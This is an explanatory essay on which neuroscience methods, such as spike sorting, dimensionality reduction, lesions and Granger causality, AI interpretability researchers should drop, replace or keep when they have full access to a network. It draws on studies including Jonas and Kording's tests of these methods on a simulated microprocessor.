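# Which neuroscience methods exist only because of limited access, and which of them AI interpretability should drop

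## What can be measured and changed in a brain and in an AI model

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems, and much of it tries to explain how the activity of nerve cells, or neurons, produces an animal's behaviour. Interpretability research explains the behaviour of artificial neural networks by studying their internal workings. Interpretability researchers have taken many of their methods from neuroscience, where access is more limited. Electrodes, microscopes and scanners each show only some part or aspect of a living brain, whereas the developer of a neural network has the entire network on a computer.

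### How neuroscientists record and alter brains

Most neurons in larger animals signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long, and influence one another at junctions called synapses. An electrode, a fine wire or probe pushed into the tissue, detects spikes directly and times them to the millisecond, but only from nearby cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the tools that would be needed to copy a brain into a computer, reports that modern probes record hundreds to a few thousand neurons at a time.

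In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when a neuron fires. They then film the glow through a microscope. Researchers have recorded about one million neurons at once this way in the mouse cortex, the outer layer of the brain. However, a typical set-up takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to separate individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Voltage imaging, a newer, related method, tracks the electrical signal itself at close to the speed of spikes, and recent experiments on zebrafish larvae have approached tens of thousands of neurons.

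Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, which is why so much research on healthy people depends on it. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by seconds. It gives one reading for each small cube of tissue, often two or three millimetres on a side. Researchers who mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex identified roughly 16,000 neurons in it. At that density, a single reading from a two-millimetre cube covers more than 100,000 neurons.

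Other methods change the brain. In lesion studies, researchers look for what a person or animal can no longer do after part of the brain has been destroyed, by accident or by experiment. Optogenetics is gentler and reversible. Experimenters give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with light. The most systematic use of optogenetics so far is in *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated some of its neurons with light and imaged the rest to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons.

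Connectomics produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. *The wiring diagram of an entire animal* (Winsor and Katz, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into slices about a thousand times thinner than a human hair, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, stack the images and trace every neuron through the stack. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

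A British group published the first connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work on the 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. Winsor and Katz count two more animals with whole-body maps, the marine larvae of a sea squirt (177 neurons) and of the worm *Platynereis* (966 neurons). The fruit fly is the largest animal with a finished map. The Scientist reported 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses for the larva, and FlyWire, the project that mapped the adult female brain, lists 139,255 neurons. A map of an adult male's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Janelia, an American research campus, describes a map of a zebrafish larva with about 140,000 neurons, which annotators are to spend about 35 person-years correcting. No mammal has a full connectome. The largest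 dense reconstruction in a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the comparable human sample is less than a millionth of the brain.

### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many small ones. Each unit, or artificial neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 1 − 0.25 + 0.1, so the activation is 0.85.

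Units sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write a whole layer in one line:

rₗ = f(Wₗ rₗ₋₁ + bₗ)

Here rₗ is the list of activations in layer l, Wₗ the table of weights leading into that layer, bₗ the biases and f the function. A forward pass computes the layers once, in order from input to output. Networks that process images apply the same small set of weights at every position of the picture. This produces a grid of activations called a feature map, which researchers usually treat as one unit.

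A network's weights start out random. A training algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats this over many examples. Because no engineer chooses the final values, a developer can know every number in a network without knowing why it behaves as it does, and interpretability research exists to explain that behavior.

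Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are networks with a design called the transformer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they work. The system first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that training has fitted to the token's possible meanings. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector, and a feed-forward layer, made of units like those above, processes each vector further. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last block, the network gives a probability for every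 possible next token. To write a longer answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. The weights stay fixed throughout, while the activations depend on the text.

### Five kinds of access

A researcher has full access to a network when they can read all its weights and activations, replay any run and set any internal value. Copying and retraining the network are abilities beyond full access. A neuroscientist has each of these abilities only in part or not at all.

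A developer can save every activation in every layer of an AI model, without measurement noise, for as many inputs as storage allows. No brain has been recorded this completely. Zanichelli and colleagues defined a whole-brain recording as one that captures more than 90 percent of neurons, each resolved singly and all at the same time, and found no organism in which anyone had achieved this. The closest were zebrafish larvae, at about 80 percent, and *C. elegans*, at about half. The million neurons recorded in the mouse are around 1 percent of its brain. Recordings are also short, and most require the experimenter to hold the animal's head still. One of the larger worm datasets, from Atanas and colleagues (2023), covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 freely moving animals, for 16 minutes each, at 1.7 readings a second. Even such recordings miss much of the chemical signalling between neurons.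 The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that act alongside the synapses.

Knowing every weight in a model gives more information than having a connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, point out that the number of synapses between two neurons does not translate directly into the strength of their effect on each other, and that a wiring diagram leaves out neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits respond) and any later rewiring. Mapping also destroys the brain, so anyone who wants activity and wiring from one animal must record the activity first, and Zanichelli and colleagues call such datasets exceptionally rare. In the worm, where maps of both wiring and signaling exist, the signals that Randi's group measured often took routes that the anatomy did not predict. A model's developer has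 a file with the sign and size of every weight, in the form the computer uses. Outside researchers often lack this file because several leading companies keep their weights private.

Optogenetics is the closest neuroscience comes to setting any internal value. Which neurons it can reach depends on genetics. Fly researchers can choose from breeding lines that target nearly a single cell type, and one strain of worm carries both light-sensitive switches and calcium indicators in all its neurons. But light pushes a neuron towards firing more or less, and does not ordinarily set thousands of neurons to exact levels chosen in advance. In an AI model, a researcher can stop a forward pass after any layer, replace any activation with any number and run the remaining layers, and can overwrite the weights just as easily.

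Exact replay means running the same model on the same input and getting identical internal values. An animal that sees a picture twice is slightly more tired or bored the second time, and the first viewing may have altered its synapses. Even finding the same cells again is difficult. *A hair-thin implant opens the entire depth of the mouse brain* (2026) describes a device that let researchers film the same cortical neurons responding to flashes of blue light on day 2 and day 7, though the brain was five days older by the second recording. A developer can store a model and an input and rerun them at any time, although the large systems that serve the public do not always reproduce exactly the same values.

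Nobody can copy a brain, or return one to birth and raise it differently. Researchers usually substitute genetically identical animals, but these are imperfect copies even in *C. elegans*, whose wiring biologists regard as unusually uniform. *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* notes a large degree of variability in synaptic connections across ten mapped worms of different ages. A developer can copy a model by copying a file, then damage each copy in a different way. Developers can also keep snapshots from every stage of training, or train again from different random weights or on data with one component removed. All of this is routine for small networks, but retraining the largest models costs so much that researchers mostly run such experiments on smaller ones.

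### Olah's essay and the limits that ethics sets

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew much of this comparison in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay that lists six advantages of studying artificial networks:

- Researchers can record the response of every neuron to any number of stimuli; sets of millions of natural images are not unusual.
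- They have the weights as well as the connections, and with patience can read algorithms off them.
- Image networks reuse weights, which leaves far fewer distinct units to study. Olah puts the early visual layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, at about 1,000 units, against some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.
- Feature visualization helps to separate cause from correlation. The researcher starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen unit responds strongly. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit responds to dogs' heads; if only an ear appears, it probably responds to ears.
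- Intervention is easy. Bau and colleagues (2018) removed trees and windows from generated pictures by ablating units, that is, by switching them off, and Hilton and colleagues (2020) blinded a game-playing system to one particular enemy while its other skills survived.
- Everyone can study the same model. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 as a car detector, whereas a neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron can never examine that neuron.

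Olah argues that many brilliant neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain after decades of work, so anyone who hopes for faster progress on artificial networks should "exploit these advantages as ruthlessly as possible". He admits at the start of the essay that he knows little about neuroscience, and he does not say which borrowed methods researchers should give up. Not all six advantages on his list are matters of access, and the list omits retraining. Weight reuse is a feature of the network's design, and it helps less with language models, which apply the same weights to every token but can still have millions of distinct units. Feature visualization is a technique that access makes possible, and Olah warns that its results depend on the constraints the researcher places on the image.

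Olah made a similar case to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so a field that couldn't understand the models could hardly expect to understand the brain. The attendee accepted the technical point but thought it overlooked the interests of the audience, many of whom want to understand animals in particular.

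*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that researchers who work on artificial networks don't have to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of an experiment or seek approval from a review board. Such ethical constraints limit access to the brain and shape the methods scientists use, just as missing or inadequate instruments do. Surgeons place electrodes in people's brains for clinical reasons, and scientists record what they can from those patients. No ethics committee would let an experimenter destroy part of a healthy person's brain, so evidence from human lesions comes from strokes, wounds and necessary operations. Olah leaves open whether artificial networks might themselves come to deserve moral consideration, which would bring similar limits to interpretability.

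### Neuroscience methods and their counterparts

| Method in neuroscience | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|
| Recording some neurons with electrodes or calcium imaging | Reading the activations of chosen units |
| Averaging a neuron's response over repeated trials | Averaging a unit's activation over many inputs |
| Tuning curve: a neuron's average response plotted against a property of the stimulus | The same curve for a unit, or a measure of its selectivity (how much more it responds to one class of input than to the others) |
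| Lesion | Ablation: removing a component or replacing its output with a fixed or unrelated value |
| Optogenetics | Overwriting activations, for example by activation patching: replacing an internal value with the value it takes on another chosen input |
| fMRI, and decoding from the scan what a person sees | Probe: a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations |
| Inferring connections from neurons that are active together | Inferring links between units from correlated activations |
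| Connectome | The network's weights |

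## When a method exists only because access is limited

Neuroscientists developed their methods on brains they could only partly measure. Some of those methods are useless to a researcher with full access to a network, while others are as useful as ever. The full-access test helps to tell them apart: would anyone still use the method if they could measure and change everything? If not, the method fails the test and exists only because access is limited.

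"Everything" here means full access to the system under study. Researchers still have limited time, money, computing power and memory. "Use" means use for a good reason, so a method kept only out of habit or because reviewers expect it does not pass. The same method can pass for one research question and fail for another.

### Why a method began, why people use it and whether it works

People who argue about borrowed methods often treat three questions as one: why someone invented the method, why people use it now, and whether it works. Representational similarity analysis shows how separate these questions can be. Keller and Eisenmann trace it to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who developed it in 2008 for measurements of human brain activity. The researcher shows a person a set of pictures, records the pattern of activity that each one produces, and makes a table of how much each pair of patterns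 differs.

Limited access was a good reason to compare whole patterns of activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer AI safety research, points out that fMRI readings average over too many neurons to study them individually. Differences between whole patterns can survive the averaging. The survey supports this with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. If each of n patterns is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a random projection onto a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/ε² will, with high probability, preserve the distance between every pair of points to within a fraction ε. The lemma applies to a scan only to the extent that each cube of tissue mixes its neurons roughly at random, but neighbouring neurons in the cortex often respond to similar things.

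AI researchers can read every unit, so they don't need the method to work around averaged measurements. They can still use it to compare separately trained networks, whose units have no natural pairing and often differ in number. If two networks process the same hundred pictures, researchers can make a 100-by-100 table for each, showing how similar its responses are to every pair of pictures, and then compare the tables. Full access does not supply the missing pairing between units, so this use passes the test.

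The comparison may not be informative. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites experiments by Maheswaranathan and colleagues on recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in as input. In these experiments, the tables partly reflected features of the networks unrelated to their function.

Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, also separates three ways a tool can succeed. It can be technically sound, meaning that its mathematics holds, it can produce interesting results, or it can be useful, meaning that it regularly helps people find out how a system works. Researchers often check the mathematics but rarely check whether the tool is useful, and their own sense of having understood something is a poor guide. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who wrote that the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable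 from the pleasure of misunderstanding".

### The argument for dropping a method

The case against a borrowed method has three premises:

1. Neuroscientists adopted the method because they lacked some kind of access.
2. AI researchers have that access.
3. With it, another procedure answers the same question at least as well, at acceptable cost.

If all three hold, AI researchers should drop the method.

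A method's origin does not settle what it is worth now, and to assume otherwise is the genetic fallacy. The argument can survive this objection because it depends on the second and third premises. If a better procedure is available and practical, researchers should prefer it whatever the history of the old one. The history mainly helps researchers see where to look, because people who design a method around a shortage tend to build the shortage into it. In Lindsay's example, neuroscientists who could record only one neuron at a time came to assume that a strongly selective neuron was an important one. Lindsay thinks that such limits "can counter-productively constrain the tools of today".

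The second premise, that AI researchers have the access neuroscientists lack, is also less certain than it looks. Some cannot obtain the weights, and those who can may still lack the quantity they want to study. A file of weights has no entry for sarcasm or for the plan of a sentence, so researchers who look for such things must choose how to measure them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that these choices shape what researchers find in a network just as they do in a brain. The results of activation patching, for example, can vary with how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the effect. Lindsay cautioned neuroscientists who hope that better instruments will be enough that recording technology "was never the only bottleneck". The premise is therefore safe where neuroscientists lacked a reading from a particular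 cell, but doubtful where they lacked an interpretation of the readings.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because the proposed replacement may answer only part of the question. A feature inside a language model is a direction that seems to stand for one thing. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers usually present stimuli, as they would in an experiment on an animal. They run many texts through the model, collect those that activate the feature most, and have another language model describe what those texts have in common. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a tool that works out a feature's meaning from the weights alone. It matched or beat existing methods on features that do not depend on context. The paper adds a second tool, CircuitLens, for the interactions that produce a feature's activation. Reading the weights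 has thus replaced presenting stimuli for only some features.

Limits on computation matter too. Researchers can compute almost anything about a small network by brute force. With a very large one, they may have to use samples and approximations even though they have every number in the network. Theorists have also proved that some questions about networks are hard for any algorithm to answer.

### Drop, replace or keep

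The three premises lead to only one verdict, and many methods need a different one. The full-access test allows for three:

- Drop the method if full access gives a better answer to every question that AI researchers would have used it for.
- Replace it with a stronger version if the basic idea is still good but the procedure contains compromises that access makes unnecessary. Optogenetics is an example. Changing some activity and watching what happens to behaviour makes sense in any network, and activation patching does it more exactly than light can.
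- Keep it for another reason if it does a job that missing access did not create, as representational similarity analysis does when researchers compare two networks.

A method may receive a verdict of "keep" because it has a legitimate purpose, even if it works badly. Researchers then have a reason to drop it that is unrelated to access.

### Spike sorting

Spike sorting is the procedure by which neuroscientists work out which neuron produced which spike. They need it because an electrode in brain tissue sits among many cells and, as *RT-Sort* (2024) explains, regularly picks up several at once. The voltage it records at time t is roughly

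V(t) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ(t − tᵢⱼ) + noise

Here wᵢ is the shape of a spike from neuron i as the electrode records it, and tᵢⱼ is the time of that neuron's j-th spike. The experimenter knows only V. Software has to use this one sum, or the sums from many neighbouring electrodes, to infer how many neurons there are, what their spikes look like and when each one fired.

In *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data*, Buccino, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in spike sorting. The software filters out slow signals, subtracts the noise common to all channels and estimates how far the probe has drifted through the tissue. A sorting program then finds the spikes and assigns each to a presumed neuron. Further checks flag doubtful results, such as a "neuron" with too many spikes closer together than a single cell could fire them. Two hours of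 recording from six probes with 384 channels each take more than two days to process on one machine. Six newer probes with 1,536 channels each take over a week, but Buccino and colleagues cut this to about ten hours by spreading the work across many machines.

Checking the result is harder still. To know for certain which neuron fired, an experimenter has to record from that neuron with a second instrument at the same time, and the existing datasets of this kind cover no more than a few dozen neurons. Buccino and colleagues therefore inserted artificial spikes into real recordings, 4,800 invented neurons in all, and measured how well two sorting programs recovered them. They defined accuracy as

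correct spikes / (correct spikes + missed spikes + false spikes)

The newer program, Kilosort4, was significantly more accurate than its predecessor and took almost twice as long.

Spikes that overlap in time are especially hard to sort. Pillow, Shlens and colleagues (2013), in *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings*, found that traditional programs generally miss them. Saccomano, Khaghani and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Spike Sorting Errors Revealed by Juxtacellular Ground Truth*, tested sorting in awake mice by placing a second electrode beside individual neurons. They concluded that the usual benchmarks probably overestimate accuracy in the awake brain. Missed spikes were concentrated where a neuron's rapid burst coincided with overlapping spikes, and about half of the false spikes probably came from overlaps the software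 resolved wrongly. Because these errors are systematic, they can look like real timing relationships between neurons.

An artificial network does not have this problem. Each unit's activation has its own place in the computer's memory, so a researcher who reads 0.85 there knows which unit produced it. Neuroscientists adopted spike sorting because they could not read cells separately. AI researchers have that access, and the direct reading is exact and takes almost no effort. All three premises hold, so AI interpretability should drop spike sorting.

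None of this counts against spike sorting in brains. *Sums of Spike Waveform Features for Motor Decoding* (2017) compared reconstructions of movement from sorted and unsorted spikes, and those from sorted spikes were better on all 16 measures. Neuroscientists also skip sorting when they can answer their question without it. *Feedforward attentional selection in sensory cortex* (2023) used the pooled spiking of neighbouring neurons for some of its analyses, on the grounds that it reliably reflects population activity.

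Full access to a language model does not make sparse autoencoders unnecessary. Most of the model's units respond to several unrelated things; Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0 and 35 percent respond to only one. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, in the hope that each feature will stand for a single thing. Like spike sorting, it separates a mixed signal, but spike sorting undoes a mixture that the electrode created, whereas the mixture in a language model belongs to the model and would still be there in a perfect recording. Full access also does not provide a correct answer to check the features against. Every spike came from a particular cell, even if nobody can tell which, but Hu and colleagues note that an autoencoder's features are not a unique way of dividing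 up the activations, and that individual features can change when researchers train the autoencoder again.

### Dimensionality reduction

Dimensionality reduction is much harder to judge. *Dynamical networks* (2017) describes its purpose as a compact description of a population's activity that uses far fewer variables than there are neurons. The most common form, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If x is the list of N activations and the researcher keeps K directions, then

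x ≈ x̄ + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_K v_K

where x̄ is the average activity, the v's are the directions and the z's are the K numbers that now stand in for N. The directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of units varies together. Each eigenvalue gives the variance along its direction. Take two units that each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so a single number in place of two keeps 95 percent of the variance.

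Neuroscientists use dimensionality reduction partly because they are short of data. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, and nobody can estimate that many correlations reliably from a few dozen presentations of a stimulus. Heller and David (2022) designed the method in *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* for this situation. Neuroscientists also need to know whether a small sample of cells can represent the rest. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (2016) used recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, together with simulated networks, and found that tens of neurons were enough to identify the main patterns of shared activity. A researcher with full access to a network has little need to compensate for scarce data or to check whether a small sample is representative.

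The other motive is to understand the data. *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* (2021) gives the example of the primary motor cortex, where tens of millions of neurons control at most hundreds of muscles. Much of their activity is therefore redundant, and describing it with a few underlying signals makes it easier to interpret. Full access increases the need for such a description, because someone who moves from a hundred recorded units to all the units of a large model has far more numbers to make sense of but can't remember any more of them than before.

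Dimensionality reduction is a hard case because human comprehension is also a limit. A reader who could grasp a million variables at once might not need a summary. But the full-access test removes only the limits on measuring and changing the system, so dimensionality reduction passes, and AI researchers should keep it because it helps people understand the data. They can drop the refinements that neuroscientists added to cope with too few trials. The directions with the most variance may not be the ones that affect the output, but with full access researchers can check by changing the activity along one direction at a time and running the rest of the network.

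### Whether to borrow more from neuroscience

Some critics think interpretability has borrowed too much from neuroscience. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) partly blames the word "neuron". A biological neuron is a physical object that people can study by itself, and early researchers wrongly assumed that each position in a model's list of activations must have its own meaning. The criticism is strong for the vectors that pass between a transformer's blocks, because little in the design gives any position a special role. It is weaker for the units inside a feed-forward layer, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. In image networks, Bau and colleagues (2020) found units with recognizable meanings and changed the networks' behaviour by manipulating them.

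*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares probes, activation patching and attention maps (displays of which earlier tokens a model draws on) to a well-known failed attempt to understand a computer chip with neuroscience methods. It describes all three as correlation maps, which is wrong for activation patching. Patching is an intervention, and experimenters usually get beyond correlation by intervening.

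Mineault and colleagues make the most detailed case for borrowing more from neuroscience. In their view, neuroscientists have a head start of several decades in studying systems with millions or billions of parts that produce complex behaviour and were designed for performance rather than transparency. They recommend methods that AI researchers have seldom tried, especially from connectomics and from dynamical systems analysis, which studies how a system's state moves and where it settles. But they accept much of the argument from access, writing that much of the neuroscience toolkit exists to get efficient estimates from noisy and partial recordings. They add that some of its most powerful tools suit recurrent systems and have no clear use in many popular AI models, and that interpretability may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas. Olah takes a similar position in *Analogies between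 Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), crediting neuroscientists with valuable lessons and feedback but recommending "a very careful eye" on the differences between the fields.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, want a more unified approach for a reason that has little to do with access. In a simple linear network, a researcher could mix the units together, adjust the weights to compensate and get the same output, so no unit is tied to a particular meaning. Biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. These constraints rule out most of the possible mixtures. Whittington and Dorrell argue that models with a few such constraints and a task to solve predict brain responses down to the tuning of single neurons. If they are right, whether a single-neuron method will work on an AI model depends on which constraints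 shaped the model, and a researcher with full access could still choose the wrong method.

Hu and colleagues recommend borrowing neuroscientists' ways of reasoning from evidence more than their instruments. They list questions that remain after a researcher finds something interesting in a network. Is a unit, a direction or a circuit the right thing to study? Does the network use the information found there? What does the component do, how does it work with the others, and what stays the same in another network or after another training run?

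Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons on both sides of a frontal motor area were active in a pattern that predicted the movement. Each side might have sustained the pattern alone, both might have held copies, or each might have depended on the other. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and the pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Exact control over every neuron would have made the experiment cleaner, but the experimenters would still have had to think of comparing one-sided with two-sided silencing.

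It is less clear that AI researchers need to learn this from neuroscience. Hu and colleagues show that people who studied image networks repeated an old mistake by treating selective units as explanations. But most of the evidence against it in networks came from AI researchers, who ablated units and measured how much performance fell. Because such experiments are easy to run on networks, AI researchers may correct these errors faster than neuroscientists did, even if they don't know the history.

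## Neuroscience methods tried on a fully known computer chip

If limited access were the only problem with neuroscience methods, they should work well on a system that researchers can measure and change completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried them on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a near-identical version, the Atari games console. The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined biologists shooting metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. To Lazebnik, understanding a radio meant being able to repair a broken one. Because a radio is far simpler than a nervous system, Jonas and Kording chose a processor, which is more complex than a radio but still understood by engineers at every level.

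An earlier project had dissolved the casings of several copies of the chip in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) connect. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring diagram. It gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and they could alter any part of the simulated chip. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of one animal and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play, so the games only started up.

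Jonas and Kording judged the methods by whether they led towards the explanation computer science students learn of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An arithmetic unit combines the numbers using adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

### What each method found

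For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 385 stopped some games but not others. (The methods section counts 200 that stopped two games and 186 that stopped one, which makes 386.) The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

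To get tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly related to it. The researchers suspect the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If the chip does different work at each stage and the picture changes too, a transistor's activity can correlate with brightness without helping to produce it.

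They also looked for coordinated activity in a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the patterns across the whole sample were far from what independent transistors would produce. The chip produces this combination with very simple interactions. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons and often hope it will reveal how the neurons interact.

Next, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within regions of the chip, much as a scanner or a large electrode combines the activity of many cells. The averages resembled brain rhythms, with different oscillations in each region. Their power varied with frequency in roughly the way that some neuroscientists take as a sign of a self-organized state in the brain. On the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation, and researchers can learn little from them about how information flows.

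Granger causality is a way of inferring influence from recordings alone. It tests whether the past of one signal, X, improves predictions of another, Y, beyond what Y's own past can do. The researcher fits two models:

Yₜ = Σₖ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

Yₜ = Σₖ bₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ cₖXₜ₋ₖ + uₜ

Here e and u are the prediction errors. If u is reliably smaller than e, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. A common measure of the link's strength is ln(var(e)/var(u)), which is zero when X adds nothing and about 0.69 when X halves the error variance. Jonas and Kording used a version that adds the other recorded regions to both models, so that a region driving both X and Y does not create a false link between them.

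On the chip, the method correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits, which store facts about recent results, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also showed communication between two parts of the decoder when the chip ran Donkey Kong, although those parts work independently, and it failed to detect the accumulator's effect on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

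Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, later measured how well such methods do on single transistors of the same chip. They disturbed each transistor and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs showed a true influence. They then scored how well methods found these influences from undisturbed activity alone. Their measure, average precision, is 1 for a method that ranks every true influence above every false one, and about 0.01 for random guessing when true influences are this rare. Granger causality averaged 0.13, no better than plain correlation. A neural network trained on known influences elsewhere in the chip reached 0.48. But Wang and Kording needed the disturbance results to train and score it, and those results already showed which transistors influenced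 which.

Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorization for dimensionality reduction. This method approximates the table of all transistor activity as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One lists a few patterns over time, and the other lists how strongly each transistor takes part in them. They kept six patterns, the number they found easiest to interpret, and compared them with 25 known signals. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip adds two numbers.

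Nobody could have built the simulation without the wiring diagram, but analyzing the diagram gave mixed results. An algorithm that sorted some of the transistors by their connections found groups with real differences in function, such as those that store a state and those that invert a signal. It also suggested several types of transistor where the chip has only one physical type, and it did not explain the computation.

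### Why better data was not enough

Jonas and Kording had plentiful, noise-free recordings of every transistor, and the methods still failed to explain the chip. A method can therefore be uninformative for reasons unrelated to access. Spike sorting, by contrast, gives neuroscientists useful information even though it exists only because access is limited. AI researchers have to check both whether a method is informative and whether limited access is the only reason for it. If they drop only the methods that limited access made necessary, they may keep some that would mislead them even with perfect data.

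Jonas and Kording used their full access to the chip mainly to supply existing methods with perfect data, so the experiment did not show how much full access can achieve. An engineer trying to understand an unknown chip would write short programs for it, perhaps one that repeats the same addition, and watch which transistors respond. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled the code, but point out that neuroscientists have no comparable way to isolate a single computation in an animal. They also set a high standard, rejecting several true results because these fell well short of explaining how the chip computes.

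### Are brains and trained networks different from chips?

A neuroscientist argues in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* that a processor is a misleading stand-in for a brain because engineers design computers in independent layers. Transistor designers and video game programmers hardly think about each other's work. Each layer has a fixed interface, so engineers can redesign one without disturbing the others. In contrast, development and learning adjust the whole brain gradually, and no part can be rebuilt from scratch while the rest carries on as before. Training also changes a neural network gradually. The essay suggests that gradual change ties the internal parts more closely to the outside world and to behaviour, which would explain why researchers find meaningful neurons in brains and meaningful units in networks but no meaningful transistors.

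The argument is strongest for the lesion results. The same transistors run Donkey Kong and Pitfall, and the games differ in the program held in memory, so the difference can't be found in the transistors. A trained image network has no separate program, and its weights contain everything it has learned about the task. Language models are a less clear case, because they use the same weights to translate a letter or solve an equation, depending on the input text.

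It is a weaker defence of tuning curves and lesions in general. Gradual training gives every part a reason to contribute to the result, but does not require each part to have one recognizable job. The essay offers its explanation as a guess and supports it mainly with successes, such as neurons that respond to one celebrity and units that researchers can use to steer a network. Those successes cannot show how often the same methods mislead. Jonas and Kording expected this kind of reply and agreed that generalizing from processors to brains calls for caution, but they saw little reason to think the methods would be more meaningful on brains. Researchers need to test the methods on trained networks to settle the matter.

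### Lindsay's proposal

Lindsay proposed such tests in 2022, partly out of concern that tools from the days of single-cell recording still shape what neuroscientists look for. A researcher picks a method and a network, checks that the network meets the method's assumptions, applies the method and then runs a new experiment to test whatever it suggested. There are four possible grades:

1. The method gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
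2. The result offers some intuition but is too vague to act on.
3. The result is clear enough to guide a new experiment.
4. The new experiment confirms it.

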